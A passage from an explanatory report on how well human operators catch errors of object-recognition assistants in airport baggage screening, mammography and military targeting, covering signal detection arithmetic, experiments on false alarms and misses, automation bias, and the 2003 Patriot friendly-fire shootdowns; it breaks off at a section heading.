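# How well human operators catch the errors of object-recognition assistants: skill, visual checking, vigilance and deskilling

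## What is the operator checking, and what errors can the machine make?

An object-recognition assistant is software that marks or names objects in an image for a person who makes the decision. At an airport checkpoint it draws a frame around a suspected knife in the X-ray of a bag, and in breast screening it marks suspicious patches on the X-ray, or mammogram. In colonoscopy it draws boxes around possible polyps on live video from inside the bowel, and in military intelligence it labels vehicles in drone footage. Researchers who study automation call the people who use these assistants operators, whether they are baggage screeners, radiologists, endoscopists or image analysts.

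The software makes errors, and the usual safeguard is visual confirmation, in which the operator looks at the image and decides whether the software's output is right. How well this works depends on the operator, which errors the software tends to make, how often real targets appear, and which images reach the operator.

### How an image becomes an alarm

Most current assistants are neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. To build one for baggage, a developer collects X-ray images of bags, has people draw a box around each prohibited item and name it, and then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes and names match the human ones as closely as possible. This takes hundreds if not thousands of images for each type of item, according to the *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of ten vendors by the Swiss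 research centre CASRA. Real examples are scarce. The largest public training collection listed in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) has over a million images, but fewer than 1% of them show a prohibited item.

Given a new image, the trained network lists candidates. Each has a location (usually an upright rectangle), a class such as "knife" or "gun", and a score for how strongly that patch resembles the examples of its class. Sorting by score ranks the candidates from most to least suspicious, but a score is not necessarily a probability. Of the patches classed as knives with a score of 0.8, the share that really are knives may be far from 80%.

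The software draws a frame around any candidate whose score reaches a threshold and leaves the rest unmarked. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a mammography product on Swedish screening images. The product scores findings from 0 to 100, and the highest score in any of the four standard views becomes the score for the whole examination. The researchers counted an examination as flagged if it scored 40 or more, a threshold that an earlier study had chosen so that the software would clear healthy women about as often as the average screening radiologist does. But the software marked findings on the image from a score of 10, so a radiologist could see a marked spot on an examination classed as negative.

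No threshold gets rid of all errors, because the scores of harmless and dangerous objects overlap. A charger lying at an odd angle can score higher than a knife half hidden behind a laptop. If the developer lowers the threshold far enough to frame the knife, the machine also frames the charger and every other harmless object that scores as high. A lower threshold therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers usually favour a lower threshold because finding more targets takes priority. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better detector or a better image, for instance a second view of the bag from another angle.

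### The errors

The machine misses a target when it raises no alarm for it. In baggage screening, the common causes are other objects lying on top of the item and an awkward orientation. For example, a knife that points straight at the X-ray source shows up as little more than a short bar. Vendors told CASRA that this is less of a problem for scanners with two views, since an item obscured in one view is often clear in the other. In the mammography study, the software failed to flag 118 of 379 women with cancer. Some of those tumours may not yet have been visible to anyone, because the study counted any cancer that doctors diagnosed within two years of the image.

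A false alarm is an alarm where there is no target. Long, pointed metal supports inside a suitcase can look like knives, and dense, heavy objects also set off alarms. The mammography software flagged 15 of 379 healthy women.

In a miscue, the machine marks a harmless spot while a real target lies elsewhere in the same image. Baggage screening is prone to miscues because of how its detectors work. Explosives detectors, the older kind of assistant, identify objects by material, whereas the newer prohibited-item detectors also use shape. An explosives detector can put a red frame around a harmless block of organic material in a bag that also holds a knife, which it cannot mark. A medical example is a mark on a harmless patch of breast tissue when the tumour is elsewhere in the image.

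Miscues are dangerous because they draw the operator's eye away from the target, but error statistics don't capture this well. Huegli and colleagues count miscues as false alarms by the explosives detector, which is a reasonable way to score the detector, since there was no bomb. A mammography study that scores whole examinations counts a mark on the wrong spot as a success if the woman has cancer.

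The last error is the wrong label, where the machine finds the object but misnames it. A detector may frame a knife correctly but call it a tool. In colonoscopy, some assistants also name the type of polyp and may label a precancerous growth "harmless". CASRA notes that finer categories make such errors more frequent. Most baggage systems show only a coloured frame by default, without the category or the score. How much the label matters depends on the decision that follows. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, observes in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst can often make do with "tank", while someone choosing a target may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90.

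According to figures collected by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, modern explosives detectors for cabin bags find 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of clean bags. For shape-based detectors, the vendors in CASRA's survey reported detection rates above 80%, often above 90%, and false-alarm rates below 5% on average. Each vendor used its own test items, so the vendors' figures are a rough guide and can't be used to rank products or compare them with explosives detectors.

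### Who looks at what

In the most familiar arrangement, the operator sees the image and the software's marks together, then decides. Airports call this on-screen alarm resolution. The screener judges from the image whether the marked area contains a real threat, and either clears the bag or sends it for a search. Alternatively, the operator commits to a judgement before seeing the marks, and may then revise it.

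Software can also sort cases before anyone reads them. A hospital might use its scores to divide mammograms into risk groups and give the high-risk group more attention. A radiologist still reads the images, but cancer is far more common in the high-risk group than in the population, and people report targets more readily when targets are common.

Finally, the machine can decide alone, and the effect depends heavily on which half of the decision it takes over. An airport can send every bag with an alarm straight to a physical search. Screeners then cannot dismiss a true alarm after a quick look at the image, but they still have to catch whatever the machine misses. Or the airport can clear every bag without an alarm and show operators only the rest. Operators can then dismiss false alarms, but they cannot catch the machine's misses, however skilled they are, because they never see those images.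 Mammography offers an intermediate case. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every image, and the software can replace one of them while the other reads as before.

The European Commission (2023) added software that automatically detects prohibited items to the permitted means of screening what people other than passengers carry, when combined with explosives detection equipment. Fraport, which operates Frankfurt Airport, announced on 22 January 2026 that it was using such software, according to the trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today. Fraport's announcement, *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, describes the deployment as a first in Europe, covering all terminals and more than 50 computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of the bag. Security staff make the final decision on the items that the software detects. Fraport did not specify whether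 staff also inspect every image that the software leaves unmarked, which determines whether they could catch an item it missed.

In April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that runs common tests of security equipment, had approved software from Smiths Detection for "alarm-only screening", in which operators skip routine image review and check only bags with an alarm. By 28 July, the public list of ECAC (2026) included products from two developers, Smiths Detection and SeeTrue. A certificate permits alarm-only screening but does not show that a given airport has adopted it.

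Military use has been less even. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, applies object detection to drone video, and Pierson credits it with moving analysts from exhaustive scanning to a supervisory role. But Pierson also writes that, as of January 2026, American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people scanning imagery by hand, and considers this a failing.

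### Discrimination and criterion

A hit rate on its own says little about a detector or a person. Anyone can find every target by reporting a target in every image. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such tasks, therefore separates two quantities. Discrimination is how well an observer tells targets from non-targets. The criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting one, and for a machine the threshold plays that part. Both come from the hit rate (the share of target images on which the observer reports a target) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean images on which the observer does the same). The formulas, which *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people classify blood cells, sets out in this form, are:

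d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the observer is guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c indicates a conservative observer, who leans towards saying "nothing there", and a negative c indicates a liberal one.

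In an experiment with airport screeners, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger simulated an explosives detector that found 75% of targets and raised false alarms on 9% of clean images. Since z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.09) is −1.34, its d′ is about 2.0 and its c is about 0.33, which is mildly conservative. A developer could lower the threshold until the detector finds 90% of targets. If the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, as the formulas assume, c would then drop to about −0.27 and the false-alarm rate would climb to about 23%. d′ would stay at 2.0, because the detector would raise the alarm more readily without getting better at telling bombs from chargers.

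### What an alarm is worth when targets are rare

When an alarm appears on a frame, the operator most needs to know how likely it is to be true. That depends not only on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F but also on the prevalence p, the share of images that contain a target. The share of alarms that are true is pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]. In the same experiment, 4.2% of images contained a bomb. The table applies the detector with a 75% hit rate and a 9% false-alarm rate to 10,000 images, first at that prevalence and then with only 10 targets. The fractions are averages over many such batches.

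| | 420 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 315 | 7.5 |
| False alarms | 862 | 899 |
| Targets the machine misses | 105 | 2.5 |
| Clean images without an alarm | 8,718 | 9,091 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 27% | under 1% |
| Silent images that hide a target | about 1 in 84 | about 1 in 3,600 |

The detector is the same in both columns. With 420 targets, it is right on 90% of all images, whereas a machine that never raised an alarm would be right on almost 96%. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of the bombs would result in 63 fewer machine misses in the first column, but roughly 1,350 more false alarms.

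The same thing happens in medicine. The Swedish researchers ran the mammography software on a test set in which half the women had cancer, and 95% of the examinations it flagged were from women with cancer. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, if only 5 in 1,000 women had cancer, the software would flag about 43 of the 1,000, and 3 or 4 of those would have cancer.

The right-hand column is more realistic. Prevalence is well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*), and for real bombs even 10 in 10,000 is far too high. Airports raise the figure with threat image projection, which inserts stored images of prohibited items into live baggage X-rays to train and test screeners. As a result, screeners see a target in about 2–4% of images, and nearly all of these targets are fictitious.

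### Compliance and reliance

Two further measures describe how an operator responds to the machine. Compliance is how often the operator reports a target when the machine raises an alarm, and reliance is how often the operator reports nothing when the machine is silent. An operator who got every image right without any help would show a compliance of 27% and a reliance of 99% in the first column of the table, and a compliance below 1% and a reliance of 99.97% in the second. Low compliance is therefore not evidence of stubbornness, or high reliance of laziness. To learn how well operators check, a researcher has to calculate compliance separately for true and false alarms, and reliance separately for correct and mistaken silence.

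Day-to-day work does not have that split. Many airports allow a screener at most 15 seconds per image, so 10,000 images take up to about 42 hours. In the right-hand column, those images produce about 900 false alarms and 7 or 8 true ones. An operator therefore learns from experience that alarms are usually false and that images without an alarm are usually safe, which is statistically correct in both cases.

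Operators also get little feedback that would correct the second lesson. When a screener sends a bag with a false alarm to be searched, the search shows that the alarm was false. When machine and screener both miss a knife, the bag goes on to the gate and usually nobody finds out. A tumour that both software and radiologist missed may be found a year or two later, often at another clinic, long after the radiologist has forgotten the image. As a result, the absence of an alarm seems safer to operators than it is.

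## When does a second look settle whether the machine's alarm is true?

An operator who checks the image can tell true alarms from false ones only if the image contains evidence the operator can read and the operator tends to make mistakes on different images from the machine.

In baggage screening, the image can lack the evidence needed to settle an alarm. Huegli and colleagues explain that trained screeners recognise a home-made bomb by its parts: a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires. If an explosives detector frames a block of cheese and the screener can see that nothing is connected to it, the screener has good reason to clear the bag. But a laptop already contains a battery, circuits and wires, so the parts of a bomb built into it are hard to pick out. A screener may study the framed laptop for the full 15 seconds and learn little about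 whether the alarm is true.

Errors coincide when whatever fooled the machine also fools the person, as a knife seen end-on may do.

### Independent and shared misses

Suppose the machine misses 25% of targets and an operator working alone misses 40%. If the misses are independent, the targets that the machine misses are no harder for the operator than any others, and the two miss the same target 10% of the time (0.25 × 0.40). A pair that reports a target whenever either finds it would then detect 90%.

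If the same targets tend to be hard for both, the pair does worse. With m for the machine's miss rate, h for the operator's and ρ for the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = mh + ρ√[m(1 − m)h(1 − h)]

At a correlation of 0.5, about 21% of targets get past both the machine and the operator, so the pair detects about 79%. The highest correlation possible with these two miss rates is about 0.71. The operator then misses every target that the machine misses, so the pair detects 75%, the same as the machine alone.

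This arithmetic assumes that operators never overrule a true alarm, but they can when they resolve alarms on screen. An operator who ignored the frames and judged every image by eye would find 60% of the targets with or without the machine, and would dismiss the machine's true alarms on the rest. The assistant therefore raises detection only if a frame makes the operator look harder at the marked spot or accept weaker evidence there.

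Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a general version of this problem for factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm calls a person to examine the data. They modelled the person and the alarm as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. They showed that the best alarm threshold for the pair differs from the best threshold for the alarm alone, which is the one designers usually choose. The best threshold for the pair depends on how the person responds to alarms and how much other work the person has, and they calculated that adjusting for these factors could bring large gains.

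Signal detection theory also gives an upper limit on what two observers can achieve if they pool their evidence perfectly. With d₁ and d₂ for their separate d′ values and r for the correlation between the random errors in their evidence:

d′ of the pair = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)]

If a detector has a d′ of 2.0 and an operator has a d′ of 1.2, the pair can reach about 2.3 when their errors are independent. When their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair can reach only 2.01, so the operator's look adds almost nothing. Both figures assume that the operator knows the machine's exact score and weighs it perfectly. In practice, a plain red frame conveys less than a score, and people do not weigh evidence perfectly.

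Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of overlapping evidence. People used an automatic alarm to help them monitor a system for abnormal states while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm received information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair distinguished abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, a condition Elvers and Elrif thought was probably closer to real life.

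An object-recognition assistant and its operator work from the same picture, so the information they use overlaps heavily. But they can rely on different features of that picture. An explosives detector, for example, goes by material, while a screener looks for the parts of a bomb. For an ordinary bag, this makes a second look useful.

### Bombs inside electronics

Huegli and colleagues removed most of that difference by hiding the bombs in electronic devices. They tested 98 certified screeners from one international airport. About half had more than a year's experience. Each screener judged 384 images, including 16 each with a bomb, a gun and a knife, all built into devices. Half of these devices were laptops and half everyday objects such as kettles and speakerphones.

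The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. Another saw them in trays with the detector's red frames. The third also had the frames, but the devices were inside packed bags, as at airports that let passengers leave electronics in their bags. X-ray experts simulated the detector by placing frames by hand on 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the 336 harmless images. Its false-alarm rate was 9%, counting the gun and knife images, which had no frames, as clean. Screeners knew the detector's hit and false-alarm rates and practised on 56 images with feedback, but they got no feedback during the test.

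| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Bombs without a frame missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms upheld | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless images without a frame reported | 9% | 3% |

The frames did help somewhat. With devices in trays, screeners found more bombs with the detector than without it. But in both groups, screener and detector together found fewer bombs than the detector had framed. With devices in bags, the share they found was:

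0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 0.39

The first product is the share of bombs that the detector marked with a frame and the screener confirmed, and the second is the share that the screener found without a frame. For devices in trays, the same sum is about 0.54, while the detector alone scored 0.75.

A lower hit rate might be acceptable if it came with fewer false alarms, as it did with devices in bags. Screeners reported about 12 of the 336 harmless images, while the detector had framed 34. But with devices in trays, they reported about 32 harmless images, nearly as many as the detector, and found far fewer bombs than it did. Some of those reports may have been for a suspected gun or knife, which the detector did not search for, so the comparison is a little unfair to the screeners.

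The second look improved on the machine's alarm but only partly settled whether it was true. Each screener saw 46 frames, of which 12 (26%) marked a bomb. When the devices were in bags, about 67% of the alarms that screeners upheld were true. However, about one in six (17%) of the bags they cleared after an alarm also held a bomb.

The average screener in this group was right on about 37 of the 46 framed images, while someone who upheld every alarm would have been right on 12. When most alarms are false, a screener who aims to be right as often as possible will dismiss most of them. That is the wrong aim at an airport, because an unnecessary search takes a few minutes and a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft.

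Huegli and colleagues attribute the difference between trays and bags to the difficulty of recognising a true alarm in a cluttered image. Their averages suggest that caution also played a part. Calculated from those averages, d′ on framed images is about 1.3 in both groups, while c is about 0.5 with trays and 0.75 with bags. The screeners who saw packed bags seem to have separated true from false alarms about as well as the others, but to have required more evidence before judging an alarm true. These estimates are rough because they rest on group averages and each screener saw only 12 true alarms. If the pattern holds, a rule about what to do with alarms might improve decisions more than further practice in reading images.

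Screeners missed 83% of unframed bombs in laptops and 60% of those in everyday objects. They found guns and knives well in all three groups, and the frames neither helped nor hindered them.

These figures should not be applied to ordinary bags, because every bomb was in a device that concealed its parts, and screeners found more bombs in earlier experiments with explosives detectors. The miss rates for unframed bombs are also based on only four per screener.

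*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In this simulation of subway screening, 18 graduate students looked for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, whose shapes are easier to recognise than a bomb inside a laptop. An assistant labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe" and was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, depending on the group. In every group, student and assistant together discriminated better than the assistant alone, but the gain in d′ shrank as the assistant's accuracy rose, from about 70% to 41% to 11%.

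The students may have tried less hard as the machine got better, but pooling the evidence would give nearly the same pattern without any change in effort. An operator with a constant d′ of 1.5 and independent errors would add about 74%, 34% and 16%. With six students per group, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the assistant, which biases the results towards a good outcome for the pair. A test of checking needs to include such participants.

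### Searching every bag with an alarm

If every framed bag goes straight to a physical search, staff open it and swab it for traces of explosive. Suppose that the search finds every bomb, and that screeners treat bags without a frame as they did in the experiment. The share of bombs found with devices in bags then becomes:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.18 ≈ 0.80

That is twice the 39% that screeners and the detector achieved on screen. A search does better partly because it brings new evidence. A swab depends on chemical residue rather than the X-ray image, so its errors have less in common with the detector's.

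Huegli and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and both assumptions could be wrong. Staff can miss a bomb when they search a bag too, particularly one built into a working laptop. Screeners who no longer have to judge alarms might examine the remaining bags more carefully or less carefully.

Searching every framed bag means searching more harmless bags. With on-screen resolution, screeners would send about 12 of the 336 harmless bags to search, 3 with a frame and 9 without. If every framed bag went to search, that number would rise to about 43. In the experiment, this would have meant 31 more searches of harmless bags and 6 or 7 more bombs found out of 16. But bombs were far more common in the experiment than at any airport. With the same detector, the same screeners and 10 bombs in 10,000 bags, about 830 extra searches would find about 4 more bombs, and real bombs are much rarer than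 that.

Whether it is practical to search every bag that triggers an alarm depends mostly on the detector's false-alarm rate. Airports and manufacturers told Huegli and colleagues in 2020 that detectors based on computed tomography could soon bring this rate below 5%, which would roughly halve the extra searches. Leaving electronics in bags also saves time at the checkpoint, since passengers unpack less and there are fewer trays to scan. The researchers recommend letting passengers leave their devices in their bags and searching every bag that triggers an alarm. They add that screeners should still inspect all the images, since current detectors miss certain bombs that a person can find by looking at the image.

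### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms respond less to the next one, even if it is true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and Huegli and colleagues use it to explain why their screeners dismissed so many true alarms. They call the effect moderate because the screeners still upheld true alarms much more often than false ones.

However, the experiment can't show how much false alarms contributed to the dismissals. The detector had the same false-alarm rate in both groups, and a screener who had never seen a false alarm might also have missed a bomb inside a laptop. To isolate the effect, researchers have to vary the machine's errors and observe how people respond.

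False alarms and misses will probably change operators' behaviour in different ways. In the earlier example, the detector has a d′ of 2.0 and 4.2% of images contain bombs. At the low threshold that finds 90% of bombs, about 15% of alarms are true, and about 1 in 180 images without an alarm contains a bomb. A high threshold might find only 50% of bombs but raise false alarms on about 2% of clean images. About half the alarms would then be true, and 1 in 46 images without an alarm would contain a bomb. An operator who learns from experience should therefore comply less with alarms at the low threshold and rely less on the absence of an alarm at the high one.

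In *Reliance-Compliance Model of Automation Dependence in High Workload* (2006), Dixon and Wickens studied people who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. False alarms reduced compliance, the tendency to act on an alarm, and misses reduced reliance, the tendency to assume all is well when there is no alarm. When compliance falls, operators respond to alarms late or not at all. Less reliance means they keep checking the raw data even without an alarm, which takes attention from their other tasks.

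This split does not always hold. A later experiment by the same two researchers and a colleague found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance (reviewed in Chen and Terrence, 2008, *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*). One suggested explanation is that false alarms damage trust in the whole system. People may also notice false alarms more, since misses often pass unseen.

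To address that possibility, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with either aid. As expected, people still complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. So the difference can arise even when false alarms are no more conspicuous than misses, and a general loss of trust can't explain it.

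Huegli and colleagues also found no significant correlation between screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire, given after the test, and their compliance or reliance. An airport that surveys its screeners about trust in the detector would therefore learn little about how they handle its alarms.

Chen and Terrence ran an experiment for the US Army in which twenty-four students sat at a simulated gunner's station in a moving armoured vehicle. They had to engage hostile targets and report civilians while supervising or driving a ground robot and answering questions over a radio. An assistant signalled the direction of hostile targets with an icon on the screen and a vibrating belt. Students who had time could check a signal by turning the gunner's view that way and looking for the target.

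Both versions of the assistant were right 60% of the time. One signalled all 10 hostile targets but also raised 8 false alarms, while the other signalled only 2 of the 10 and raised none. This table shows the share of targets the students found, depending on what they had to do with the robot.

| | Watching the robot's video | Supervising the robot | Driving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets, false-alarm-prone assistant | 78% | 55% | 64% |
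| Hostile targets, miss-prone assistant | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Civilians, false-alarm-prone assistant | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| Civilians, miss-prone assistant | 58% | 47% | 41% |

With the miss-prone assistant, students found five or six of the ten hostile targets although it had signalled only two, so they must have been searching on their own. They also tended to find more civilians, whom neither assistant ever signalled, than with the false-alarm-prone assistant. This fits the idea that people keep looking when they know a machine misses things. The false-alarm-prone assistant signalled every hostile target, but students still missed between a fifth and nearly half of them.

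Chen and Terrence found that the results differed with how well the students said they could focus and switch their attention. Those who rated themselves highly did worse with the false-alarm-prone assistant, apparently because they stopped acting on its signals. Those who rated themselves low did worse with the miss-prone one, apparently because they waited for signals that never came. The study had only 12 students per assistant, so the finding needs repeating before anyone uses it to choose gunners, but it suggests that a threshold that suits one operator may not suit another.

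Chen and Terrence cite a review of earlier experiments which concluded that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. That threshold is hard to apply when targets are rare. In the baggage experiment, the detector was right on 90% of images, but the screeners still dismissed about half of its true alarms.

### Radar analysts and soldiers

In 2007, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force for *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*. The analysts examined pictures from synthetic aperture radar, an airborne radar whose images look little like photographs and are hard to interpret. Each picture contained 10 to 18 objects, some military targets and some distractors. A simulated assistant put red rectangles around certain objects, and the analysts knew what share of the rectangles were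 right. For comparison, they also worked through mirror images of the same pictures without rectangles.

| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets found, without → with rectangles | Distractors reported, without → with rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

With the good assistant, the analysts reported more targets and more distractors. With the poor one, they reported fewer of both, and found fewer real targets than with no assistant. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, did not change significantly. Setter and colleagues conclude that the rectangles changed how much evidence the analysts demanded before reporting an object, but not their ability to tell targets from distractors.

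This result is disappointing for the good assistant, because its rectangles are right four times in five and an analyst who combined them well with the image should discriminate better. The average d′ did rise from 1.58 to 1.79 with that assistant, but with 12 analysts the difference could easily be chance. The experiment does show that a warning about reliability works as a general instruction to report more or to report less. An analyst who hears that two rectangles in three are wrong becomes more sceptical, but doesn't learn from the warning which ones are wrong.

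An assistant's task is easier when the operator can tell whether an alarm is true by looking at the right spot. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner and colleagues, 2017), 28 soldiers searched an immersive virtual environment for human figures and decided whether each was hostile or friendly. Highlighting the figures improved detection, especially in night scenes, and helped the soldiers tell hostile from friendly more accurately.

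The researchers then made the system more likely to highlight hostile figures than friendly ones, or the reverse, so that a highlight became a hint about identity. The soldiers adjusted their criterion to this bias, but by less than the odds justified. Psychologists call this common pattern "sluggish beta" (beta is another measure of the criterion). Operators who only partly follow a machine's hints lose some of the benefit of correct hints but are partly protected from wrong ones. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling soldiers about any known bias.

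### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In all these experiments the operator could at least look at the target. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system instead see what MIT Technology Review describes as a "variety of icons on a screen", which show how the computers have classified objects from radar data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews twice shot down friendly aircraft after the system misclassified them as missiles.

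On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew on watch for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

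The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its descent fit criteria meant to cover the many such missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The board also concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not have used the simpler, unencrypted identification signal as a backup because it had not loaded the codes.

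The lack of a reply was already one of the features Patriot uses to identify hostile missiles, so it gave the crew no independent evidence, although it must have looked to them like confirmation. A single fault on the aircraft contributed to the machine's error and removed the crew's best chance of catching it. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the errors of machine and operator were strongly correlated.

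Independent evidence existed in the wider picture of friendly flights, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board considered it likely that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly. Waiting might also have helped, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

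A Patriot battery shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, over central Iraq on 2 April, killing the pilot. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile but this time notified its coordination centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Agreement between two posts is weak confirmation if both depend on the same system's tracks.

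American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and 2 of them hit friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) blames automation bias, which means following the machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the army left this out of the crews' training and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) agree in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, and point out that a person had confirmed the engagement in some of the incidents.

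The official account is less critical of the crew that shot down the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The two accounts are compatible, since crews were told to trust the machine, both in the rules and in training. But "automation bias" suggests that the crews neglected evidence of their own, which is only partly true for the Tornado. The general who asked for Hawley's inquiry complained that operators lacked awareness of what their displays showed, so a more attentive crew might have found grounds for doubt, but nobody in the battery could look at the aircraft itself.

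The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to produce a false alarm eventually. A crew that knew this, and knew about the test results, would have had a reason to hesitate even without seeing the target, but still no way to tell the Tornado from a missile.

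The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also called for repairs to the identification system and better sharing of data between air-defence units, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. In the Tornado case, shared data would probably have mattered more than extra control, because the Patriot crew could already hold fire but lacked information that contradicted the symbol on the screen.

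## Why do operators miss objects that the machine failed to flag?

When the machine raises no alarm, the operator has to search the whole image, rather than examine one spot and judge whether the object there is dangerous. People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at, so the operator has to look at one place after another, recognise a target on reaching it, and decide when to stop searching.

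Researchers who record eye movements sort misses by how long the operator looked at the target. In a search error, the operator never looks at it. In a recognition error, the operator looks at it too briefly to recognize it, and in a decision error, the operator looks at it for some time but judges it harmless. An assistant that misses a target could make all three errors more likely. Its marks elsewhere in the image may draw the operator's eyes away, and the lack of a mark on the target may lead the operator to stop searching sooner or require stronger evidence before reporting it. Operators who know that software has already checked the image may also search it differently than they would alone.

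### Cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten operators from the British public breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The operators read 60 examinations without software and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial product that marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included many examinations that the software got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

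| Median share that operators reported | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the software wrongly marked | 79% | 61% |

With the software, operators found little more than half as many of the cancers it had missed as without it. They also reported fewer of the healthy women it had marked, which is an improvement, but both changes mean fewer reports. If we treat these medians as hit and false-alarm rates, the criterion c rises from about −0.7 to 0, so the operators seem to have required much more evidence in the second round.

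*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's trade-press report on the full study, gives an example. Without software, six of the ten operators marked a suspicious region on a normal mammogram. With software, only two did, although the software had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Perhaps a low score reassured operators about regions that would otherwise have worried them.

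The researchers also tracked the operators' eyes. On the cancers that the software missed, the rate of fixations (pauses on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Taib and colleagues interpreted this as "reduced search effort" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. It's hard to see how that alone could lower sensitivity by 32 percentage points, unless the missing fixation was usually the one on the tumour. Fixations also became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers' abstract links this to the software's false alarms, while AuntMinnie links it to the misses, but a fiftieth of a second would not explain much in either case.

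The 32-point fall is large, but it comes from a small pilot study under unusual conditions. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, far more than in real screening, and the software was wrong on 28 of 60 examinations. Everyone read without the software first, and no comparison group read the set twice without it. Anything else that made the operators more cautious in the second round could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the software. Memory is unlikely to explain the fall, since remembering a case should have helped them find the cancer again. The operators also had little experience with such software, and people who use it every day may behave differently.

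### Marks pull the eyes

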